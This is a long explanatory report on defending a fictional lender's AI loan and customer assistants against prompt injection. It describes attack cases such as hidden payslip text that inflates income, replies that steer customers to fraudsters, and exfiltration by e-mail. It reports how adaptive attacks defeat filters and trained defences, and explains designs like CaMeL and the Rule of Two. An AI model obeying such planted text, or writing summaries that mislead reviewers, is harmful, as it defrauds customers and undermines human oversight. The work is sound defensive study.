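Lending Agent's *Prompt injection*, the documentation for a demonstration loan assistant, takes this approach further. The model can only propose a step, and ordinary software ignores the proposal unless the earlier steps are complete. The model can't write to the application or submit it, and separate code computes eligibility and price. According to the documentation, an injection through a field such as the employer's name would at worst produce a confusing reply. The application would be safe, but this understates the risk to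 the customer, because a clear and convincing reply could direct them to a fraudster's telephone number.

Changes to contact details need a different check, because software can't look up whether Pask has a new telephone number. Fernhill can use step-up authentication, asking for extra proof of identity before a risky action. The proof has to involve something that was already linked to the account before the request, such as a passkey or a code sent to the old number. Pask should enter the code on a separate screen in the app, so customers don't get used to typing security codes into the chat.

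Customers who have lost the old telephone are often the ones who most need help. Fernhill can offer them a slower route in which an employee checks an identity document, a notice goes to every contact address already on file, and the change takes effect after a few days. Until then, Fernhill should send nothing personal to the new address. This also blocks attacks in which planted text causes the assistant to change the address and then e-mail the customer's file to it.

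Limits on lending and account changes reduce the damage when a check has a bug. Fernhill could allow one change of contact details per applicant per month, pay loans only into an account in the applicant's name, and cap the total it lends each day without an underwriter's review. It should also count unusual events across all customers. The attack on Meta affected 20,225 accounts over about six weeks, an average of roughly 450 a day. An alarm on password resets sent to addresses new to the account might have revealed the attack much sooner, even though each request on its own looked like it came from a customer who needed help.

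### What a human approver can catch

Fernhill could also require an underwriter to approve every loan and every sensitive change. This is worthwhile for unusual cases, which need judgement, but it is a weaker control than it appears.

The approval has to apply to the exact action that follows. While designing his lending experiment, Arslan discovered that his system, which had passed all its checks, could apply a person's approval of a payment of 100 to one of 1,000,000. The agent could change the amount while the approval request was pending, and the system linked the person's answer to the payment attempt without checking whether its details had changed. Fernhill should store the applicant, the amount and the receiving account with each approval, and cancel the approval if any of them changes.

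Reviewer fatigue is harder to fix. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending more actions for approval can make a system less safe, because a reviewer on their three-hundredth routine request will probably approve a malicious one, while someone who gets five requests will read them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents involving agents that work on computer files. In 80 of them, users had turned on automatic approval, and 31 involved approval requests that didn't make the consequences clear. These reports don't show how common the problem is among underwriters. But if Fernhill's assistant sends 300 requests a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, reviewing them takes ten hours. Having code settle the routine requests and pass on only 12 would reduce that to 24 minutes.

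The problem is more serious when the compromised model writes the summary the underwriter relies on. The underwriter reads that Hale's income is €6,200 and that his employer has confirmed it, opens the statement, and sees a normal page. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) relays a warning from Google DeepMind that attackers may design harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers' trust in automation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the facts needed to judge an action may be missing from the request for approval. For example, a request to submit Hale's file does not include the lower income shown in his bank data.

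Summaries can mislead even without an attacker. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) had models decide whether to approve actions that someone claimed were authorised. Llama 3.1 8B approved 5% of the risky actions when the note marked the claim as unverified, and 60% when it didn't. Some other models approved nearly everything even with the mark. Ordinary summarising and compression often removed the mark, and after both steps, three models approved 57 to 81% of the risky actions. A better summariser kept the wording 98% of the time, but approval of risky actions stayed above 40%.

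The approvers in Hu's experiment were models, mostly small ones, so the percentages don't apply to underwriters. But an underwriter who reads "income confirmed" can't tell that an earlier version said "not confirmed". Hu recommends keeping the verification status as structured data attached to the claim. At Fernhill, ordinary software should build the approval screen from the database and show both incomes, their sources and both ratios. An underwriter who sees "€6,200, uploaded statement" next to "€3,900, bank data" has a reason to stop before approving the loan. The model's summary can appear below, labelled as the assistant's.

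Fernhill can measure whether its underwriters actually stop. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends recording how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. If underwriters approve a 12-page file in four seconds, the assistant is in effect making the decision. The same paper suggests planting incorrect proposals and blocking them before they take effect, as does *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). Some of Fernhill's planted files should combine a clean summary with a false income, because that is the mistake hidden text is most likely to cause, and a test with only obvious errors would miss it.

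## Choosing filters, prompts and models that resist injected instructions

Code can refuse a loan that breaks the affordability rule, but it can't stop an assistant from giving an underwriter a false summary or telling Pask to ring a fraudster. The risk of these harms depends on how often the model follows instructions planted in the text it reads. Fernhill can try to lower that rate by changing the prompt, adding a filter, or choosing a model trained to resist such instructions. Vendors often quote a low attack success rate, which is the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Many of these rates come from tests with a fixed list of attacks, and they can rise steeply under an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

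### Marking outside text and repeating the request

The cheapest method is to mark outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues at Microsoft, 2024) tests three ways of doing this. Delimiting puts a special symbol before and after the document. Datamarking replaces every space in the document with a special character. Encoding converts the document into another notation, such as base64, which a capable model can read directly. In each case, the developer describes the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

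Hines and colleagues generated 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to abandon the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised them, a warning in the prompt barely helped. Delimiters roughly halved the attack's success rate from about 60%, datamarking cut it to about 3%, and encoding cut it to zero. Datamarking didn't measurably harm the model's performance on ordinary tasks. Encoding made GPT-3.5-Turbo much worse at them, though GPT-4 could handle it. The researchers advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who learns the symbol can type it into the document. With datamarking, Fernhill's software can choose a character that never occurs in normal text and strip it from all incoming text.

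Google tried a variant on e-mails, inserting a marker every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), this worked mainly because it broke up the tokens in the planted phrases, and it would probably work poorly in some languages. If that explanation is right, the markers do less than their designers hoped to teach the model where text came from, and an attacker could look for wording that still works with the markers inserted.

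Developers can also repeat the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads the real task last. This technique, called prompt sandwiching, adds only a few words to the prompt. It is suited to attacks that try to divert the model from the user's request. It probably does little against text that leaves the task unchanged but adds something to the answer, like the false reauthentication request in Blue41's test.

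### Training models to rank or ignore instructions

Marking relies on a model that has not been trained to respect the marks. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow the more privileged source when two instructions conflict. It compared the models of the time to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges. The first version had three privilege levels and used artificial conflicts to train GPT-3.5, according to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), which extends the idea to five levels.

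Model providers now train models to give more influence to text with a privileged label, and *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains why this makes correct labelling a security requirement. If Fernhill's software pastes an applicant's letter into the developer's instructions, as Copilot Studio did with the form comment in ShareLeak, the training helps the attacker. So Fernhill should check which label each field in its inventory receives. Even a correct label doesn't guarantee safety, because Ye and colleagues found that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

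Researchers have also trained models to ignore any instruction that appears in data. In *StruQ* (2024), a front-end program puts the developer's prompt and the data into separate parts of the input, and the model learns from examples to follow only the prompt. In the original tests, the model resisted a wide range of injections written by people, with little loss of usefulness. It resisted less well when a program optimised the injections by trying many variations.

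SecAlign tackled that weakness by training the model to prefer responses to the trusted instruction over responses to the injected one. In *SecAlign* (2024), optimised attacks succeeded against two undefended models 89% and 97% of the time, and they succeeded less than a quarter as often against SecAlign as against StruQ. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) summarises SecAlign's original result as an attack success rate close to 0%, even for strong optimised attacks. However, *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) retested StruQ and SecAlign and found that both made models somewhat less useful, contrary to the original claims.

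Fernhill could use either method only if it can change the model's parameters. If it rents a model from a large developer, it has to rely on that developer's training.

### Filters and the problem of rare attacks

A filter is a separate classifier or rule that inspects text going into or out of the model. Input filters are often small language models trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. They are quick and work with any main model, but they are weaker on text that doesn't resemble their training examples, such as the payment reference that got past a European bank's filters.

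Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw the same problem in *FINHARNESS* when they tested the input filter PromptGuard on 107 attacks against a simulated finance agent. The filter examined 311 steps and let them all through. The researchers explain that it had learned to recognise stock phrases, whereas these attacks used false authority and forged documents. Making it more sensitive would mostly have produced false alarms.

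An output filter has more evidence than an input filter because it can compare the model's answer with the customer's question. But it must either delay the answer until the model has finished or judge incomplete pieces of it. If the app displays the text before the filter has checked it, the filter may act too late, as the safeguard did in SearchLeak.

False alarms are a serious problem for any filter because attacks are rare. Suppose a bank receives a million payment references a day, ten of them malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious references and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. On an average day it catches 9.5 attacks and raises

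$$999{,}990 \times 0.005 \approx 5{,}000$$

false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{9.5}{9.5 + 5{,}000} \approx 0.2\%$$

An analyst would have to read more than 500 alarms to find one attack. At a minute each, reviewing a day's alarms would take over 80 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the filter's false alarm rate would have to fall from one in 200 harmless references to about one in 105,000.

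The filter is still useful, but people can't review every alarm. The bank's software could automatically withhold a flagged reference from the model and let the app display it straight from the database. The 5,000 false alarms would then make some answers slightly less helpful. The same policy would do much more harm with uploaded documents, because withholding a genuine payslip could delay Pask's loan.

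Fernhill also has to decide how much text to scan at once. If its filter has the same 0.5% error rate and scans each payment reference separately, an honest applicant with 100 transactions has a chance of

$$1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 39\%$$

of triggering at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Scanning the whole statement at once would produce fewer chances for error, but the filter might overlook one malicious line among a hundred harmless ones. A vendor's false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to a sentence, a document or a whole application.

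### How twelve defences fared against adaptive attacks

The 95% in the payment example applies only if attackers don't change their text to get past the filter. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who do. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted automated attacks to each defence and ran an attack competition with more than 500 people. Attacks then succeeded over 90% of the time against most of the defences.

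Prompt-based defences did badly. On a test of agents that use tools, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The third prompt-based defence failed to a similar extent, though it was meant to stop users from extracting harmful content, which is a different problem from Fernhill's.

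Training models on known attacks didn't reliably protect them either. The attack success rate against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96%. An automated attack on StruQ succeeded in every case the researchers tried. A third trained defence, this one aimed at harmful content, failed completely.

PIGuard did best of the four filters, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time. The rate was above 90% for PromptGuard, Protect AI's detector and Google's Model Armor. Combining several filters didn't solve the problem.

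The remaining two defences relied on a test hidden from the attacker. One, MELON, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless dummy task. If the model makes the same tool call again, the outside text probably caused it. Attackers succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about this procedure and 95% of the time when they knew about it. The other defence, Data Sentinel, also failed to stop attackers from redirecting the model.

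These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers used different tests for different defences. They also gave the attackers generous conditions, including ample computing power and, for the filters, a confidence score after each attempt. A stranger who sends Pask a two-cent transfer gets no such feedback. A fraudster could get some by applying for a loan and watching how the customer assistant reacts to various documents, or by buying access to the same commercial filter. Attackers' success rate against Fernhill might therefore be well below 90%, but Fernhill has no good reason to expect the near-zero rates reported in the original papers.

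Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against crude attacks. They also draw a lesson from image recognition, where training models against a fixed set of attacks failed but generating new attacks throughout training gave meaningful protection. Some developers of large models now use a similar method.

### What developers report for their 2026 models

OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that learned through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. Its results appear in system cards, which are developers' reports on a model's abilities and safety. The GPT-5.6 figure in the table below comes from TechRepublic, and other results come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, and those for Claude Opus 5 come from Schneier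 on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Gray Swan is a security company that collects attacks through public competitions.

| Model | Setting | Attempts allowed | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | Off | 0% |
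| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |
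| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Not stated | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks on coding, tools and computer use | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The results for Opus 4.6 vary greatly by setting. A vendor could truthfully quote a 0% attack success rate from one setting, even though repeated attempts succeed more often than not in the other. Neither setting closely resembles Fernhill's, where the model reads letters and calls a few narrow tools.

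Figures from different cards aren't comparable, even when the tests have the same name. Anthropic's card reports a Gray Swan result of 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol with 15 attempts, while OpenAI's reports 27.0%. OpenAI used 1,810 attacks from two 2026 competitions, and Anthropic may have used different attacks or model settings. Opus 5's 2.0% therefore isn't comparable with Astra's 8.5%. Comparisons within one card are more reliable, and they show progress. Anthropic's figure fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and OpenAI's fell from 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 8.5% for Astra.

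OpenAI's internal result for Astra, 0.21%, may partly reflect familiarity with the attacker, because OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red approach and then tested it with GPT-Red's attacks. The Gray Swan attacks came from outside OpenAI, so they are better evidence of how Astra handles unfamiliar wording. The 0% result for Opus 5's browser agent comes from 129 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of real attacks, an agent with a true failure rate of about 2% could still have no failures.

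*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 outside participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models, most of which had extended reasoning switched off. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer hid this from the user. The competition was only partly independent, because Gray Swan ran it with support from several developers, whose employees co-wrote the paper with staff from UK and US government institutes and others.

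The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have replaced both, but the gap suggests that the choice of model makes a large difference. A low rate per attempt can be misleading, because at least one attack on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios. Successful attacks on each model accumulated at a roughly steady pace, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. People also defeated Meta's 70-billion-parameter SecAlign model.

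Agents that called tools were more vulnerable than coding agents, at 4.8% against 2.5%. Tool use is the closer match to Fernhill, so its team should be especially careful with claims based on coding tests. Real attackers would usually know less than these contestants, who could see the conversation and knew which tool call to target. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They also found that attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked against each of the other models 44 to 81% of the time, so choosing an obscure model in the hope that nobody has written attacks for it would be a poor strategy.

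### Checking each action against the user's request

An input filter that scans only a document has no access to the user's request. FinHarness, built by Jia and colleagues, examines each action a finance agent proposes before the agent takes it. One set of rules scores the user's messages for warning signs, such as pressure to hurry or a reference to an approval that doesn't exist. Another scores the proposed tool call, for instance by checking whether the agent is about to change an important record without verifying anything first. The risk for that step, *s*, is the higher of the two scores.

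A language model then judges the action. It receives the user's request, the proposed call, the warning signs and at most two earlier steps. The judge is normally a cheap model, but FinHarness switches to a stronger one at step *t* if the last five scores add up to more than 1:

$$\sum_{i=t-4}^{t} s_i > 1$$

In one attack, each step scored only 0.22. The total reached 0.88 after four steps and 1.10 after five, which triggered the stronger judge. The agent then referred the case to a person. FinHarness blocks an action if the judge rates it unsafe. If the judge's verdict is uncertain, FinHarness gives the agent the warning signs, and the agent may still go ahead.

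Jia and colleagues tested FinHarness on FinVault, the simulated financial workflows of Yang and colleagues, with 107 attacks and 107 legitimate requests. FinHarness reduced attack success from 38.3% to 15.0%, while approval of legitimate requests fell only from 41.1% to 39.3%. The low approval rate mainly reflects a weak agent, since it was below half even without FinHarness. Using the strong judge at every step cut attack success further to 8.4%, but required 4.7 times as many calls to that judge.

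A simpler system that used the strong judge at every step, without FinHarness's rules, allowed 17.8% of attacks, which isn't significantly different from FinHarness's 15.0%. The main benefit of the standard version is therefore that it needs the expensive model less often. Timing made more difference, because attack success rose to 38.3%, the same as with no added defence, when the simpler system judged each action only after the agent had taken it.

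Two other systems reduced attack success to 2.8% and 0.9%, but approved only 8.4% of legitimate requests. A lender that looked only at attack success rates might choose one of these systems and then find that it blocks most legitimate requests.

FinHarness was also weak against blunt instructions. In a separate set of attacks, it let through 25% of 24 direct injections, compared with 8.3% for a cheap judge model alone, partly because its stronger judge model sometimes classified an injection as safe when the attacker included an excuse. Jia and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, and they warn that their results don't show resistance to attackers who know the rules.

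FinHarness was then tested on the financial part of Agent-SafetyBench, a general safety test. That part contains 27 attacks and 26 supposedly legitimate requests. Successful attacks fell from 11 to 6, but FinHarness seemed to refuse far too much, approving only 5 of the legitimate requests, compared with 10 without it.

Jia and colleagues searched the test for a stock injection phrase and found it in 16 of the 26 cases labelled legitimate. In one, the user asks about somebody's public profile, and text in the profile tells the agent to e-mail the user's list of payees to a stranger. The unprotected agent sent out financial data in four of the 16 cases, and the official scoring counted these leaks as correctly completed requests. FinHarness prevented all four leaks, which lowered its score. Of the ten clean cases, FinHarness approved five and the unprotected agent approved six.

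Those 16 cases resemble Fernhill's problem more closely than FinVault does, because the instructions arrived in data that the agent fetched. FinHarness's rules rated them as almost no risk. Its judge caught the theft of payees because looking them up had nothing to do with the user's question. The method should work when an underwriter asks for a summary of Pask's file and the assistant proposes to e-mail a stranger. It wouldn't catch a false summary, because that involves no suspicious action.

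The contamination also gives buyers a reason to read some of the harmless examples used to calculate any advertised false-alarm rate. A search for one phrase would miss attacks with different wording, so there may be more than 16 attacks among the examples labeled harmless.

### What speaks for each choice

The table compares the methods for a lender such as Fernhill. The last column concerns a determined attacker who can adapt to the defence.

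| Method | Cost | Delay | Lost usefulness | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datamarking | A small change to the software | Almost none | Little | Weak |
| Encoding | A small change, plus longer inputs | Small | Can be severe with weaker models | Probably weak |
| Repeating the request | A few extra words | Almost none | Little | Weak |
| Input filter | A small extra model and the handling of false alarms | Short | Harmless text withheld | Weak |
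| Output filter | An extra check on every answer | The answer may have to wait | Good answers withheld | Uncertain |
| SecAlign-style training | Training and running an open model | None per answer | Some | Weak |
| Model trained to resist injection | The model's price and retesting after a change | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | Better, but not dependable |
| Judge for each action | Usually one extra model call per action | One model call per action | Some legitimate actions blocked | Untested for FinHarness |

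Fernhill should start with a model that resists injection well and make sure its software labels outside text correctly. The model affects every answer, including false summaries that a check on actions would not catch. Datamarking adds little overhead and is worth using as long as Fernhill confirms that the assistant still reads tables and payslips accurately. An input filter suits payment references, which the software can withhold automatically, better than documents that an applicant needs Fernhill to read. A judge is worth the delay before the assistant sends an e-mail or changes contact details, but probably not every time it looks up the applicant's own file.

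Microsoft already combines strengthened instructions and spotlighting with a detection product called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Combining methods is sensible, but Fernhill can't calculate the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates. If a filter misses 5% of attacks and the model follows 2%, multiplying gives 0.1%, or one attack in a thousand. This is valid only if the two failures are independent, and text bland enough to get past the filter may also be the text the model is most likely to follow.

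## Separating the model that reads outside text from the one that acts

Filters and resistant models make an injection less likely to succeed. Fernhill can also assume that one will eventually succeed, and design its assistants so that the attacker gains little from it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states that once a model has read outside text, that text must not be able to trigger a consequential action, meaning one with harmful side effects. At Fernhill, such actions include sending an e-mail, changing contact details, fetching another file and submitting an application.

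Fernhill's assistants currently break this rule, because the model that reads Pask's payslip also chooses the next tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they propose agents that can do less. A lender can accept these limits more easily than most firms, because its assistants do only a few jobs.

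### Two models and a controller

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed splitting the work between two models. The planner, which he calls the privileged model, takes the user's request and can call tools but never reads outside text. The extractor, which he calls the quarantined model, reads outside text but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

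Suppose an underwriter asks for a summary of the latest e-mail in Victor Hale's file. The planner sends the controller a command to fetch the e-mail. The controller stores the text under a name such as VAR1 and returns only that name to the planner. When the planner requests a summary of VAR1, the controller sends the text to the extractor and stores the result as VAR2. The planner then sends a command to display VAR2. Instructions hidden in the e-mail reach only the extractor, which can't call any tools.

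The extractor may repeat the planted instructions in its summary, so its output is as suspect as the e-mail. The planner must therefore never see that output. Willison allows an exception for output that ordinary software can check, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories.

He also called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets outside text reach the planner undoes the protection. Planted text can still persuade a user to copy private data and paste it somewhere unsafe.

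### Patterns that suit a lender

Many of Fernhill's tasks don't need two cooperating models. For customer-service chatbots, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the model choose from a fixed list of actions without seeing the results. When Pask asks whether her payslip has arrived, the model selects "show documents received" and the app displays the list straight from the database. Text in her file can't influence the model, because the model doesn't read the file. But the assistant can't explain or discuss what the app displays, and it will turn away reasonable requests that no action on the list covers.

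A fixed plan lets the assistant do more. The model commits to a series of tool calls before it reads any outside text, and ordinary software then holds it to that series. If the plan is to read Pask's documents and e-mail her a list of missing pages, planted text can't add another e-mail or change the recipient, but it can still change the e-mail's contents.

Fernhill can also process each document in a separate model call that returns a tightly limited answer, such as whether the file is a payslip, and use software to combine the answers. Malicious text in Hale's bank statement could then at most cause a wrong answer about that statement, and couldn't affect how the assistant reads his guarantor's payslip.

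Because Fernhill knows most of its tasks in advance, its engineers can write many of the plans themselves. They then need a model only to match the underwriter's request to a plan and to read the documents.

### How CaMeL works

Willison's design still lets outside text supply the details of an action. Suppose an underwriter asks the assistant to send a salary query to the address in an employer's letter. The planner correctly decides to extract the address and send the query, but hidden text in the letter can make the extractor return an attacker's address. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified this flaw in 2025 and designed CaMeL, short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning", to fix it. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) and *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describe how it works.

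1. The planner receives the underwriter's request but none of the records. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with calls to fetch the letter, extract the address and send the query.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a value from the letter, the interpreter asks an extractor with no tools to return it in a set format, such as an e-mail address.
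4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and its permitted readers. A value calculated from other values inherits their labels, so the extracted address carries the label of the letter.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the details of the call and their labels, then allows or denies the call.

Fernhill's policy might allow a salary query only if the recipient's address came from the company register or the underwriter typed it. The software would either reject an address from an uploaded letter or ask the underwriter to approve it. It would also check whether the recipient may read everything in the message. For example, an employer may see a question about Hale's salary but not his bank transactions.

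This design may also appeal to banks because it can keep the customer's documents from the company that hosts the planner. The planner needs a powerful model but receives only the request, while the extractor can be a smaller model that runs on the bank's own computers.

CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it, so a long task may fail at its last step. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. At Fernhill, that check could reject any plan that submits an application without first checking the applicant's identity. It can't evaluate values that become known only during the run, and it may block some safe plans because it simplifies loops.

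The guarantee also depends on the labels following the data everywhere. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter. For instance, inserting an untrusted value into a longer text made it count as trusted. A program could also reveal whether a balance exceeded some threshold, because CaMeL updated labels only on the branch of the program that ran. An attacker who can't reach the planner would struggle to get it to write a program that exploits the second gap, but an innocent plan might trigger the first by inserting an extracted value into a sentence.

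### FIDES and limited answers

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels data and checks policies before tool calls. Its planner chooses one step at a time instead of having to write a complete program at the start. The planner can see trusted results, while the software hides untrusted ones behind variable names. This lets it adapt when, say, the database shows that Hale has already sent a document.

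The labels record who may read each value and who could have written it. If *x* has readers *R*ₓ and possible writers *W*ₓ, and *y* has readers *R*ᵧ and possible writers *W*ᵧ, anything derived from both has

$$R_{xy} = R_x \cap R_y \qquad\qquad W_{xy} = W_x \cup W_y$$

In the joint application, Pask's uncle guarantees her loan. She and the underwriter may read her form, and her uncle and the underwriter may read his payslip. Only the underwriter may read a summary of both, and either relative could have planted text in it. Software can determine who may read the summary and whose text could be in it, without relying on a model to identify what is confidential.

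FIDES also accounts for how much information an answer can carry, from one bit for a yes or no to no set limit for free text. A policy can therefore let a yes or no from an untrusted e-mail influence the next step but block free text from the same e-mail.

### A payslip reduced to three values

Hale e-mails Fernhill a payslip that shows monthly pay of €3,900. The page also contains hidden instructions for any assistant that reads it to report the pay as €6,200, fetch application 20418 and send that file to an outside address. An underwriter with Hale's file open asks the assistant what Hale has sent this week.

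Fernhill's engineers have already written the plan for this question. Software fetches the new e-mails on the open application and gives each one, with its attachment, to a fresh extractor that has no tools and no other records. The extractor must return

- a document type: payslip, bank statement, identity document, employer's letter, proof of address or other;
- an amount from €0 to €99,999.99;
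- a date within the past year.

Ordinary software checks that all three values fit and puts them into a fixed sentence for the underwriter. If a value doesn't fit, or the type is "other", the underwriter reads the e-mail without the assistant's help.

There are six types, ten million possible amounts and about 365 dates, so the answer can carry at most

$$\log_2(6 \times 10^7 \times 365) \approx 34 \text{ bits}$$

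That is about four characters of ordinary text, too few for an e-mail address or a useful instruction.

| Aim of the hidden text | Result |
|---|---|
| Send data to an outside address | Fails: the extractor can't send anything, and the plan has no e-mail step |
| Fetch application 20418 | Fails: the plan fetches only from the open file |
| Give the underwriter a link or telephone number | Fails: the fixed sentence has no room for one |
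| Report €6,200 instead of €3,900 | Works |
| Pass off a letter as a payslip, or an old payslip as a recent one | Works |

Fernhill therefore still has to compare the amount with Hale's bank data before using it in a decision.

The three values also leave out things the underwriter should know. If Hale mentions in the e-mail that his job ends next month, the assistant will report only a payslip. Fernhill could add one more bit, a yes-or-no answer to whether the e-mail contains anything else important, and ask the underwriter to open the original if the answer is yes. An attacker could force the answer to "no", but that would only hide the attacker's own message.

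### What the tests found

The CaMeL paper claims that the system "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", a set of simulated agent tasks with planted attacks. Later tests support the claim on security but show a large drop in performance on ordinary tasks. In the table, the FIDES results use GPT-4o, and the results from Garby and colleagues use GPT-5.2. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, tested an adapted version of CaMeL on all of AgentDojo's tasks.

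| Test | System | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costa and colleagues, banking | Ordinary agent | 98.8% | 48 |
| Costa and colleagues, banking | FIDES, policies on | 52.5% | 0 |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies off | 67% (32 of 48 runs) | 1 of 240 completed runs |
| Garby and colleagues, banking | CaMeL, policies on | 38% (18 of 48 runs) | 0 of 231 completed runs |
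| *SecureClaw*, all tasks | CaMeL | 30% (29 of 97) | 0 of 629 |

Separation stopped nearly all the attacks in the Garby test even with the policies off. In 97 of the 144 task-attack pairings, the attack needed a tool call that a sensible plan for the task would never include. Turning the policies on blocked the remaining attack but nearly halved the number of completed tasks. The test doesn't show that Fernhill can do without policies, because its attacks used fixed wording, and an attacker who knew the design would target the details of permitted calls.

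*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks that adapt to the defence. A language model rewrote each injection over six rounds, using only the injection's success rate as feedback. This raised the success rate against the PIGuard filter from zero to 28% on GPT-4o-mini. CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences overall, but it also reduced completion of ordinary tasks the most on four of the five models.

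The losses would probably be smaller at Fernhill. Several of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on it, for example by paying a bill. Strict policies prevent this, but a lender has little reason to offer that service.

The FIDES results also make the design look better than it is, because Costa and colleagues knew in advance where the attacks would be and marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Fernhill has to work out which fields are untrusted from its own inventory. Costa and colleagues also tested a version without strict output formats, so the results provide no direct evidence for the payslip design.

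Google has adopted part of the idea in its Chrome browser. According to Google Cloud, a separate model, partly inspired by CaMeL, receives only a description of each action the browser's agent proposes and can veto it. But Google acknowledges that the main planning model still reads web pages and is therefore vulnerable to injection. Chrome's design is closer to having a judge model check each action than to full separation.

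### Meta's Rule of Two

A team that can't build CaMeL can still apply a quick test to its design. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

- A: the agent can process untrustworthy input;
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in one session. If it needs all three, its actions should require human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft but also covers harmful changes to records.

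Fernhill's customer assistant fails as first built because it reads payslips and payment references (A), has Pask's file (B), and can send e-mail, change contact details and submit applications (C). Limiting it to Pask's file reduces the damage, but the assistant still has her private data, so B remains. Fernhill can restrict C by fixing the e-mail recipients, requiring proof of identity for contact changes and building lending checks into the submission tool. The assistant then roughly matches Meta's example of an e-mail agent that may write only to trusted recipients.

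The staff-side assistant also has all three properties, and it can't do its job without A and B. The simplest change is to let it draft e-mails and changes to records but leave the underwriter to send the e-mails and make the changes. Alternatively, Fernhill can split the work between two sessions. One session reads the documents but has no consequential tools. A fresh session has those tools but receives only checked values, such as the document type.

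The rule is easy to remember, but it can make a design look safer than it is. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers. An assistant with only A and B could still show Pask the false reauthentication request from Blue41's test. Meta also warns that a user may confirm an action blindly. This is a serious weakness because the exception for supervised agents depends on somebody paying attention.

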